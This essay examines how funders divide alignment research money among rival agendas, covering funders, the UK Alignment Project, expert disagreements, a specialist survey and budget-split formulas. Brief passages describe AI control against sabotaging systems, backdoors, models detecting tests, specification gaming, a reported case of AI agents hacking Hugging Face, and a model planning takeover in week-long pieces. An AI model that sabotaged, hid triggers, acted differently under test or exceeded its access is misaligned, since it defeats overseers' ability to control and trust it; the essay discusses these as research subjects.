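# Dividing alignment research funding among rival research agendas when experts disagree

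## The funding decision and the agendas that compete for money

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) adds that they should do so without harmful side effects, and that the methods should keep working as AI becomes more capable. Nobody yet knows how to achieve this for systems far more capable than today's, and researchers disagree about which approaches have any chance of working. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund the research, and each has to divide a limited budget among approaches whose supporters often doubt the value of the others.

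A research agenda is a line of work with its own account of what makes AI unsafe and what would fix it. Some agendas are mainly foundational research, in which researchers look for definitions, theorems or general theory, often without experiments on current models. Others are mainly empirical research, in which they test methods or measure behaviour on existing AI models. Many agendas mix the two. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, set out to prove "asymptotic guarantees", theorems that a training method produces a safe system in the limit, given enough good human data, training time and model capacity. UK AISI expected such theorems to supply one part of the argument that a system is safe, and evaluations of the model's behaviour and internal workings to supply other parts. The team also ran experiments to check that the theory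 applied in practice.

### The agendas, from theory to experiment

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* is a convenient list of eleven research areas, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. UK AISI wrote it for its own grant programme, the Alignment Project, and deliberately favoured areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers more ground, with about 800 links, but Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader reported that the paper titles in one entry appeared to be invented. The review is a better guide to what people are working on than to the details.

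Agent foundations is at the theoretical end and has no heading of its own in the UK list. Its researchers look for precise definitions of agency, optimisation and similar ideas that a plan for aligning a very powerful AI might need. Researchers in the closely related area of "tiling agents" study how an aligned system that rewrites itself could become unaligned, and what would prevent this.

The UK list opens with information theory and cryptography, followed by computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. The best-developed example is debate. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information, and training rewards the winner. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, a person could supervise a system that knows more than they do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2025 that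 in one version, prover-estimator debate, the prover's claims are mostly correct once both players have settled into their best strategies. The theorem is not yet ready for practical use. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and that the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. Theorists in this area, including some cryptographers, also study backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently on a particular input. Detecting a backdoor before the trigger arrives may be impossible, and they want to know when a defence exists.

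In economic theory and game theory, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are studying the rules and incentives around deployed AI systems, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Part of their project concerns memory. Developers can deliberately make an AI system forget, which may let them shape its behaviour in ways that aren't possible with people.

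UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* describes approaches that include both estimating the chance of dangerous behaviour too rare to turn up in testing and building systems that track their own uncertainty. Scientist AI, a project of Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, fits into this category. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims.

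Learning theory is the study of how training produces a model's behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Developers could then better predict, and perhaps steer, what kind of model they end up with.

The middle of the list mixes theory and experiment. Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, includes work on specification gaming, where the system earns its reward in ways the designers did not want. Cognitive scientists study the people who supply the training signal, whose limited attention, biases and moral blind spots lead to errors. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* aims to design evaluations that limit these errors.

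From there on the work is mostly empirical:

- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Sparse coding, one of its busiest strands, breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can match to concepts.
- Benchmark design and evaluation covers the measurement of behaviour. A team at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen is studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make the test worthless.
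- Post-training and elicitation methods change a model's behaviour, or draw out its abilities, after the main training run. In inoculation prompting, researchers instruct a model to misbehave mildly during training, so that the misbehaviour is less likely to spread into bad conduct generally.
- AI control starts from the assumption that a system may be working against its users. Researchers look for protocols that still get useful work out of it while catching or blocking sabotage. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, pioneered this agenda.

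Control researchers study how to stop AI systems from causing harm even when the systems try to, while alignment researchers in the narrow sense study how to build systems that do not try. The Alignment Project funded both, and the broad sense of "alignment research" includes both.

Effort is very uneven across these agendas. For 2025, Arb Research listed 10 outputs in agent foundations, 22 in control and 57 in red-teaming, where researchers attack current models to see what they do. It also estimated that more than 500 people, mostly in AI companies' post-training teams, adjust models' behaviour by optimising the models' output. Counts of papers are a crude measure and may overstate the share of effort going to empirical work, since Arb Research concedes that they mostly capture problems on which someone can already write a paper. Still, a grant to agent foundations supports a noticeable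 share of that field, while red-teaming is already crowded.

### Who pays

The largest outside funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It published its totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Most of the other figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, itself a small funder, last updated the bulletin on 1 November 2026 and says it often relies on best guesses.

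| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn expected | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together; the 2024 figure was $168m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m expected | Manifund's estimate; includes biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m expected | AI safety in general; the 2026 figure is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
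| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly AI risk, including efforts to restrict AI by law; three smaller rounds on other themes still pending |
| Lightcone Commons | none | about $45m expected | First round only; no list of grants published by 1 November |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m expected | Mainly academic research on AI safety; the 2026 figure is Manifund's estimate |
| UK Alignment Project | – | £27m | Alignment and control research; companies and charities supply part of the money |
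| AI Forge (US government) | – | about $1.5m per award | University-led work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the investor Jaan Tallinn has long made grants, uses a method called the S-process to calculate grants from evaluators' stated valuations. Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026, uses a closely related method. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. AI Forge is a joint programme of two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Besides the Alignment Project, the British government has run smaller schemes. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund with up to £200,000 per project and a set of 20 grants on how AI affects wider society. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams.

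Only the Schmidt Sciences row and the two government rows come close to measuring research alone. Coefficient's "fieldbuilding" category includes activities such as training and recruitment, and its "security" work is a separate field from alignment. Totals also depend on how alignment research is defined. Manifund counted $409m for 2025 from Coefficient's public grant lists because it added up two whole funds, one of them for catastrophic risks in general. Those lists also leave out some of Coefficient's biggest AI grants. Any yearly figure for "alignment research" funding therefore needs a definition, and two figures are comparable only if their definitions match.

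Under any definition, the money comes from a few funders. Manifund's table lists thirteen, which together expect to give about $1.85bn in 2026. Some of this money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient accounts for roughly 54% of the total, down from about 72% in 2025. Funding is more concentrated than these shares suggest, because three of the thirteen funders rely heavily on the wealth of two men, Moskovitz and Tallinn. Besides funding Coefficient, Moskovitz put $29m into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, to which Tallinn gave $34m, and both men backed the first round of Lightcone Commons.

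### The UK Alignment Project's first round

UK AISI published more than most funders do about how it chose projects. It opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15m. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to first send an expression of interest, with at most 500 words on the problem and their approach and another 500 on deliverables and timetable. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness, and the team's ability to deliver.

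UK AISI shortlisted 101 teams. Each then worked with a "research sponsor", who helped it refine its plan and budget during a period scheduled to last four weeks. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced 60 winners, based in eight countries. About one applicant in thirteen succeeded. The first stage eliminated roughly seven in eight applicants on the basis of a few pages, while six in ten of those who reached the second stage won a grant.

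By then new partners had added £12m, bringing the fund to £27m. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, and an even split would have given each project about £450,000. The backers included public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy, investors, and four companies that build or sell AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6m.

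OpenAI gave its reasons for funding outside researchers in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It argued that its own staff are best placed for research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, but that outsiders are not at a disadvantage in conceptual and theoretical work, which would matter most if today's dominant methods fail to scale. OpenAI also said that its money did not influence selection and only paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. That is plausible for a backer that joined late. But the application guidance let each funder in the coalition score proposals by its own criteria, so the backers as a group could influence which projects were selected.

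The winners came from mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. UK AISI's own team favoured debate-style theory, but money also went to the Bergemann and Morris project, the Stanford optimiser, Scientist AI and the ELLIS work on test awareness. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that four researchers in Canada had won support and that the money for its own two projects came through CIFAR, the national research organisation.

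The advisers had different reasons for supporting the fund. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln told UK AISI that they valued the search for provable guarantees. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, hoped that technical work would both reduce the risks and clarify how severe they are. Bengio also sat on the advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. The board's stated job was to guide the fund's direction, and separate reviewers assessed the proposals, but it is hard to keep advisers and applicants completely separate in such a small field.

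The government announced a second round for the summer of 2026, but according to the fund's web page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely that year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. Members of the team that ran the first round have helped to found Resolution, an alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving has granted it $160m, more than four times the value of the UK round.

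### Why the choice is harder than ordinary grantmaking

A funder of medical research also backs ideas that mostly fail, but a clinical trial normally reports results before doctors prescribe the drug to millions. Alignment has no equally good trial. UK AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones. Those methods can't be fully tested until the more capable models exist. Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, may arrive within a few years. A funder who waits to see which agenda succeeds may find out too late for the money to help. Partial evidence arrives earlier, such as a proof or an experiment in which a monitoring method catches a model's sabotage. But researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from it about future systems, so it often doesn't settle the argument between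 agendas.

A funder's mistakes do more harm when it controls a large share of the money. When many funders of similar size judge independently, an agenda that one of them wrongly dismisses can find money elsewhere. An agenda that Coefficient dismisses has to rely on the remaining funding, much of which comes from people who know one another and read the same arguments. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research instead of open applications, and it expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. Its size also lets it build an organisation from nothing and support a research group for years without asking the group to assemble a dozen small grants.

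Grantmakers are also in short supply. Coefficient names staff time as the main limit on its impact. Manifund counted 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient's AI-focused teams, or more than $20m per person if the organisation commits $1bn this year. Coefficient has responded by speeding up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10m for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

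It has also made larger grants, and most of the grants above $20m it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Large grants to trusted teams take far less staff time per dollar than sixty small ones, each with its own sponsor and review, so an agenda pursued by scattered individuals could lose out for reasons unrelated to its merits. Small, unfamiliar theoretical projects without a well-known leader are more exposed to this. The funder need not be biased against theory itself, since the Tsimerman grant went to mathematics and Resolution describes its approach as a bet on theory combined with automated research.

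### Three decisions

A funder in this position decides how much money each agenda gets, which proposals to fund within each agenda, and what terms to attach to the grants. The terms cover how large the grants are, how long they run, and what recipients must show along the way. People arguing about alignment funding often conflate these three decisions.

The Alignment Project had to make all three decisions. UK AISI favoured some agendas over others before anyone had applied, by choosing eleven research areas and giving preference to those it thought underrated. It used the five criteria and the expert panel to choose proposals. Its terms were monthly payment in arrears, on condition that researchers reported against agreed milestones.

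Skill at one of these decisions does not carry over to the others. A panel of complexity theorists may rank debate proposals very well but be poorly placed to judge whether debate deserves more money than interpretability, because its members have all committed their careers to one answer. Similarly, drawing lots among good proposals does not settle how much money the lottery should distribute.

If a funder doesn't decide how to split its money between areas, its choice of proposals will determine the split. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its main 2026 round into three tracks and expected to give $2m to $4m through its Freedom track. The recommendations for that track came to $31m, more than twice the total for the Main Track. These tracks are not research agendas, but spending across agendas can drift from a funder's expectations in the same way. The funder might welcome the drift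 if the proposals were better than expected, or it might realize too late that it had funded a mix of work that nobody chose.

Payment rules can also undo a decision about agendas. Monthly payment against milestones suits an experiment with known steps and a university that can cover salaries in the meantime. It works much less well for a mathematician who can't say in advance what she will prove and has no institution to support her. UK AISI allowed payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances. With terms like these, a funder could set aside a third of its budget for foundational research and still drive away some of the people it meant to support.

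## Stating what the disagreement is about

Knowing only that experts disagree about agent foundations doesn't help a funder much. One critic may expect powerful AI to arrive before the theory is finished, while another may think the theory doesn't describe anything people will ever build. News that AI will take longer should win over the first critic but not the second. It therefore helps to break the dispute into claims narrow enough for an evaluator (a person who judges proposals for a funder) to give each one a credence, which is the probability a person assigns to a claim.

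Five questions come up repeatedly when people argue about foundational and empirical research:

- How soon will transformative AI arrive?
- Do findings on current models carry over to much stronger ones?
- Can anyone check a theory before it is needed?
- Would AI companies do the empirical work anyway?
- Does the work also speed up dangerous capabilities?

Funders' published lists of research areas rarely show what experts disagree about. In UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the length of an entry mostly reflects what the institute and its collaborators have worked on so far, and UK AISI asked readers not to treat length as a sign of importance.

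### How soon transformative AI will arrive

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution and previously of UK AISI, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years. His argument is mainly about training data. Models are already good at tasks with a clear right answer, such as coding. Companies are spending heavily on data for tasks without one, and models are getting better at turning poor records of human work into usable training exercises. His interviewer, Tom Reed, started from similar premises but estimated ten years, because companies would be slow to collect data on tasks such as running a business or an election campaign. Irving agreed that it could take ten years and said he hoped it would.

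One of Coefficient Giving's AI teams plans for transformative AI to arrive within a few years, while the others hedge across different dates.

Early arrival of advanced AI usually counts against foundational research, which can take years to pay off. Resolution concedes that no theory non-profit has yet changed how companies train their largest models, and that doing so within two or three years would be immensely difficult. It backs theory anyway because it expects AI to do much of the research. If that is right, early arrival counts more heavily against a mathematician working alone than against one with a large budget for AI. Evaluators should give two credences for theory, one for early arrival and one for late.

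### Whether findings on current models carry over

Irving dates his disagreement with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, to blackboard sketches at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. According to Irving, Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expects a sharp change once models pass human level, because people will no longer be able to judge their output and none of the existing evidence comes from such models.

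Irving gives the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, but when they added poetry to its training, it wrote racist poems. Reed objects that a much more capable model would surely learn to avoid racism in poems too. Irving accepts that generalisation improves with capability but thinks companies are relying on it too heavily.

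Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, has offered a different reason for optimism. By Reed's summary, Shah argues that developers will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, and that models won't learn to take over the world because it isn't a winning strategy in so short a time. Irving replied that a model could write a multi-year plan in a week and then carry it out in week-long pieces.

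Anthropic set AI agents to find fixes for ten alignment failures, including deception. The best fix for deception beat ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a different kind of test, a behavioural audit over many turns of conversation. This is some direct evidence that fixes can carry over across a modest step. It is much weaker evidence that they would carry over to a model whose work people can't check, which is the case Irving worries about.

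What researchers learn about how safety methods fail may carry over to stronger models better than the methods themselves. While at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, before a judge who didn't know the answers. Some debaters won with a long, complicated, false argument whose flaw neither side could find. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and he thinks any method in which AI systems help supervise AI could run into the same problem. An evaluator could reasonably doubt that today's safety methods will work on stronger models and still value experiments that uncover problems like this one.

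### Whether theory can be checked in time

When it announced its $160m grant, Resolution argued that theory has "more sources of ground truth than empirical metric climbing". Metric climbing means adjusting a model or method until its score on some test improves. A proof is either valid or invalid, but a test score can improve because the model has become safer or because the method exploits a weakness in the test, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

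In its launch post, Resolution added that researchers who alternate between theory and experiment check their results in two different ways, so a false result has to pass both checks. Irving also thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments. Developers can reward an AI system for a valid proof without having a person judge whether the work was good.

Resolution itself provides some of the best replies. Its theorems will describe simplified settings, so even a formal proof will leave something to test by experiment. AI systems make mistakes, and these are hardest to catch in research that depends on a sense of what is worth trying. Resolution refers readers to Bowkis and colleagues' *Automated alignment is harder than you think* for more on that danger. Experiments have also worked very well in machine learning for decades. Irving believes this is why companies neglect theory,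 and admits they might be right.

### What AI-produced proofs change

Resolution launched in June 2026, and developments since then have tested part of its case. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results whose arguments came from an AI system, which then wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in model use.

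In October OpenAI released 722 more papers, many of them with Lean code. It withdrew three over a sign error, none of which had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians can now do this checking themselves. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model. Resolution was right that proofs would become easy to produce and check.

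Lean checks a proof only against the statement someone gives it. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, separates translating a claim into Lean from proving it there. If the translation is wrong, Lean can certify the wrong theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, highlighted the Xena post's count that, of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one of those papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

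The same distinction applies to OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, while the accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many.

A further difficulty is that alignment researchers have no agreed definition of an agent or an aligned system, whereas mathematicians agreed on what the Poincaré conjecture meant long before anyone proved it. Software could confirm every line of the theorem on prover-estimator debate without showing that anyone can train the estimator the theorem requires. *Resolution* itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

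Mistakes of this kind can also last. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) agrees that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warns that a rushed attempt to formalise all of mathematics would do lasting damage. In alignment, AI could easily prove hundreds of theorems built on a poor definition before anyone noticed the problem.

What this means for a funder depends on what a foundational project lacks. A team with a precise conjecture and no proof needs far less money than it did a year ago, and may get more from a budget for AI than from another salary. A team looking for the right definition has gained less. AI-generated proofs may let it work out a definition's consequences quickly and discard bad definitions, but people still have to decide which consequences are bad.

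### Whether AI companies would do the work anyway

A grant achieves little if it pays for something a company was about to do. Resolution believes that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and Irving says the companies do hardly any theory. He also argues that so many safety researchers already work at these companies that one more adds less there than in a government or a non-profit. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, seems to see a gap too, as he described the new organisation's portfolio as "under-resourced research bets" in *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026). Anthropic's use of AI agents to find alignment fixes suggests that companies will do plenty of empirical work without a grant, and perhaps do it faster than outsiders.

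AI developers won't necessarily do all of the empirical research themselves. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expert Survey* that a developer can have an incentive to understate what its model can do in order to meet regulatory standards, which gives it less reason to look for hidden abilities. Some work also needs an outsider, such as the independent investigation that Redwood Research's chief scientist helped to carry out after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face over several days. Coefficient Giving staff have recommended more than $70m over two years for Redwood, so the largest funder is backing outside empirical work as well as Resolution's theory. Evaluators should consider whether developers would do the work for each project separately, since an answer for "empirical research" as a whole would be nearly meaningless.

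### Whether the work also speeds up dangerous capabilities

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, expects large-scale public funding of alignment to do more harm than good, and a major reason is that he thinks it would speed up progress in capabilities. A respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues had a similar worry about research on forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow. The forecasts might help people prepare, but they could also help developers build stronger models.

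Resolution is more relaxed about publishing. It plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after reviewing whether the research could do harm as well as good (dual use), because open results make it easier for organisations to work together.

Theoretical work may also speed up AI capabilities. Irving says companies train models on vague tasks partly by having models judge the results, so better methods for supervising AI with AI could also help companies train more capable systems. Few evaluators would say there is no chance of a speed-up, so a funder learns more by asking whether it would be large enough to cancel the project's benefit.

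### What specialists said in 2025

In a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew well. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them took part. About half of those who gave their background worked in academia.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10bn in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10m more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The organisers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score. They left out 29 areas with too few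 ratings and ranked the other 76.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting abilities as models scale | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 6 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Applying and validating interpretability | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
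| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Embedded agency (theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (a branch of interpretability) | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |
| Optimisation and loss landscapes (machine learning theory) | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3 |

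Evaluation and monitoring scored highest and theory scored poorly, but this is weaker evidence against foundational alignment research than it looks. The three lowest-ranked areas were in general machine learning theory, and each had only three raters. Embedded agency ranked just above feature and circuit analysis, which is empirical. The tractability question also favoured work that produces results within two years, and people answered it before AI systems began proving major theorems, so their tractability scores for theory may be out of date. The importance scores are harder to discount, since embedded agency scored more than a point below the monitoring of agents.

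The spread of answers is at least as useful to a funder as the averages. Detecting hidden abilities had a variance of 0.29, averaged over the two questions, so its 16 raters largely agreed. Verifiable and robust architectures had a variance of 2.80, out of a maximum of about 4 on a five-point scale, which occurs when half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5. Its middling rank therefore comes from averaging enthusiasts with raters who saw little value in it.

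With so few raters, one person could move an area many places in the ranking. Different people also rated different areas, so part of the gap between two areas' scores may reflect how generous their raters were. A low importance score could mean either that the rater doubted the theory would apply to real systems or that they thought it irrelevant to severe harm.

### Whether to defer to the typical researcher

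Wentworth would object to using averages like these. He argues that the ideas that spread through a field are those its middling researchers find convincing, because there are so many of them. The best researchers may see that the work is flawed but be unable to stop it. He points to psychology, where weak studies flourished while the typical researcher didn't know enough statistics to recognise them. A funder that doesn't understand the field itself defers to the recognised experts, and so ends up paying for what the typical researcher likes. Alignment has nothing like medicine's clinical trials, so its funders may never discover the mistake. Wentworth thinks the most dangerous problems are the ones on which researchers get the least feedback.

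Critics reply that ordinary researchers can often tell whose work is better and follow it, as engineers do when a colleague's machine visibly outperforms theirs. They also point to large fields that have thrived on public money, such as machine learning and French mathematics. These examples support Wentworth's argument as much as they count against it, because engineers can test a machine and mathematicians can check a proof. His argument is stronger for the search for definitions than for alignment work with a similar check, including theory that ends in a proof.

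A more practical objection is that a funder who ignores the typical researcher's views needs someone better to trust. Wentworth prefers funders who understand the problem themselves, but one critic who had talked to AI safety funders reported that they also rely mostly on superficial signs. A funder who can't judge the research may be no better at identifying someone who can.

The researcher Dan Braun also wishes the median AI safety researcher would take on more ambitious problems, but he blames the incentives created by jobs and funding. If he is right, researchers may already know which problems matter and avoid them because nobody will pay for the work. The funder could then trust their judgement and change what it rewards.

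### A worked example with two evaluators

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The foundational project seeks a theorem about supervising very capable AI, and the empirical project tests a monitoring method on current models. The table gives the credences of two invented evaluators, A and B, on each question. The last column shows how A's scores, as percentages, would change if A adopted B's answer to that question alone.

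| Claim | A | B | A's scores with B's answer (foundational / empirical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives within three years | 60% | 40% | 26 / 12 |
| A method that works on current models still works on much stronger ones | 30% | 60% | 23 / 24 |
| Theory gives a checked, relevant result in time, if AI arrives within three years / later | 20% / 40% | 15% / 30% | 17 / 12 |
| A company would do the empirical project anyway | 50% | 40% | 23 / 14 |
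| The empirical project speeds up dangerous capabilities enough to cancel its benefit | 20% | 10% | 23 / 14 |

A's score for the empirical project is the chance that the method carries over, that no company would have done the work anyway, and that the project does no harm that cancels its benefit, which is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.12. For the foundational project, A first averages over the two arrival dates, which gives 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.28. Both evaluators give a 10% chance that a company would do the theory anyway and a 10% chance of cancelling harm, so A's score is 0.28 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.23. A therefore prefers the foundational project, 0.23 to 0.12. The same calculation for B favours the empirical project, 0.32 to 0.19.

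The question about carry-over is the only one that reverses either ranking, and it reverses both. With A's answer, B would prefer the foundational project by 19 to 16. A and B could argue about when AI will arrive without changing either ranking. A expects AI sooner than B does and still prefers theory.

Even if A and B compromised on a 45% credence in carry-over, they would still favor different projects because of their smaller differences on the other questions. A would switch to the empirical project only above about 57%, and B would switch to the foundational one only below 36%.

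The arithmetic treats the answers as independent and success in either project as equally valuable. An evaluator should give a theorem more weight if they think it would protect people from far stronger systems than a monitoring method could. Even so, the funder now knows to ask what evidence would move A above 57% or B below 36%. A might name a repeat of Anthropic's deception test across a much larger jump in capability, and B might name a failure in that test.

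## Working out how widely to spread the money

The two invented evaluators could afford only one project. A funder with $100m can support several agendas and has to decide how much each gets. Suppose it is choosing among agendas A, B and C (the letters now stand for agendas, not evaluators), with a credence of 0.6 that A is the right one, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Exactly one is right, and money spent on the other two achieves nothing. The funder finds the expected value of a split by multiplying each credence by the good that agenda's money would do if the agenda were right, then adding the three results.

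The best split depends on marginal value, which is the good done by the next dollar given everything already spent on the same work. If the next dollar is expected to do more good in one agenda than in another, the funder should move money from the second to the first until the expected marginal values are equal or the second has no money left.

### Three assumptions about returns

Under constant returns, the hundredth million does as much good as the first. A dollar for A is then worth 0.6, a dollar for B 0.3 and a dollar for C 0.1, however much each already has. A dollar for A is always worth the most, so the split is 100/0/0.

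Most people expect diminishing returns, meaning that marginal value falls as more money goes to the same work. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of an agenda's budget adds the same amount of good, and marginal value is one divided by the budget. If A, B and C are the three agendas' budgets, the expected marginal values are equal when 0.6/A = 0.3/B = 0.1/C. The budgets must therefore be proportional to the credences, which gives a 60/30/10 split.

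Square-root returns lie in between. Doubling the money multiplies the good done by about 1.41, and marginal value is inversely proportional to the square root of spending. A's credence is twice B's, so the square root of A's budget must be twice that of B's, which makes A's budget four times as large. By the same reasoning, A gets 36 times as much as C. The budgets are therefore proportional to the squares of the credences, in the ratio 36 to 9 to 1, which gives A about 78% of the money, B 20% and C 2%.

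C's budget ranged from nothing to $10m even though the credences were the same each time. A funder that assumed logarithmic returns would have to raise its credence in A from 60% to 78% to give A as much money as it would get at 60% under square-root returns. People who argue about whether their credence in A should be 60% or 70% can easily be making different assumptions about returns without noticing, and that difference may affect the budget more.

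Only the ratios between the credences affect the split. If the funder thought there was a 50% chance that all three agendas were wrong, and halved every credence, the split would stay the same. If success in B would be worth twice as much as success in A, the funder should double B's credence before calculating the split.

The logarithmic formula misleadingly makes the first dollar given to any agenda infinitely valuable, so even a hopeless agenda with a credence of 0.001 gets $100,000. On a more realistic curve, such as log(1 + spending/$20m), value grows roughly in proportion to spending for the first $20m or so and logarithmically after that. The split is then about 73/27/0, with nothing for C.

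### Estimating the shape

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a theoretical argument for logarithmic returns. He considers a research field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude. He assumes that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each new order of magnitude of difficulty takes about ten times the resources of the last and yields roughly the same benefit. If they know less and work on every problem at once, returns fall off somewhat more slowly. In one of his examples, with 100 problems, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts marginal value by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule.

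These assumptions suit interpretability, which has many separate problems, better than the search for one definition of agency. Cotton-Barratt argued earlier that the expected benefits of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty are also roughly logarithmic, but he warned that the rule can fail at the beginning or end of a field. Agent foundations, still a very small field, may well be near its beginning. Returns can also fall faster than the rule predicts. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that if lines of inquiry differ in promise by orders of magnitude, and researchers can roughly tell which are best, progress slows towards a ceiling.

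Funders also have rules of thumb. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016), then running Open Philanthropy, guessed that once a cause such as AI risk was receiving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. That is a power law with an exponent of 0.3 (the square root has an exponent of 0.5), and it implies a split of 69/26/5. His guess was about whole causes and is ten years old. Coefficient now gives far more than tens of millions a year, so either returns fell more slowly than he expected or the field has grown enough to use more money.

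A funder can roughly estimate how an agenda's returns change with funding by asking evaluators what it would achieve with one budget and then with double that budget. If it would achieve twice as much, returns are constant. An answer of 1.4 times as much means square-root returns, and 1.2 times is close to Karnofsky's guess. Both questions are needed because one answer gives only a single point on the curve, as when O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists what $10m more would achieve in each area. The S-process already collects marginal values from evaluators in roughly the form a funder needs.

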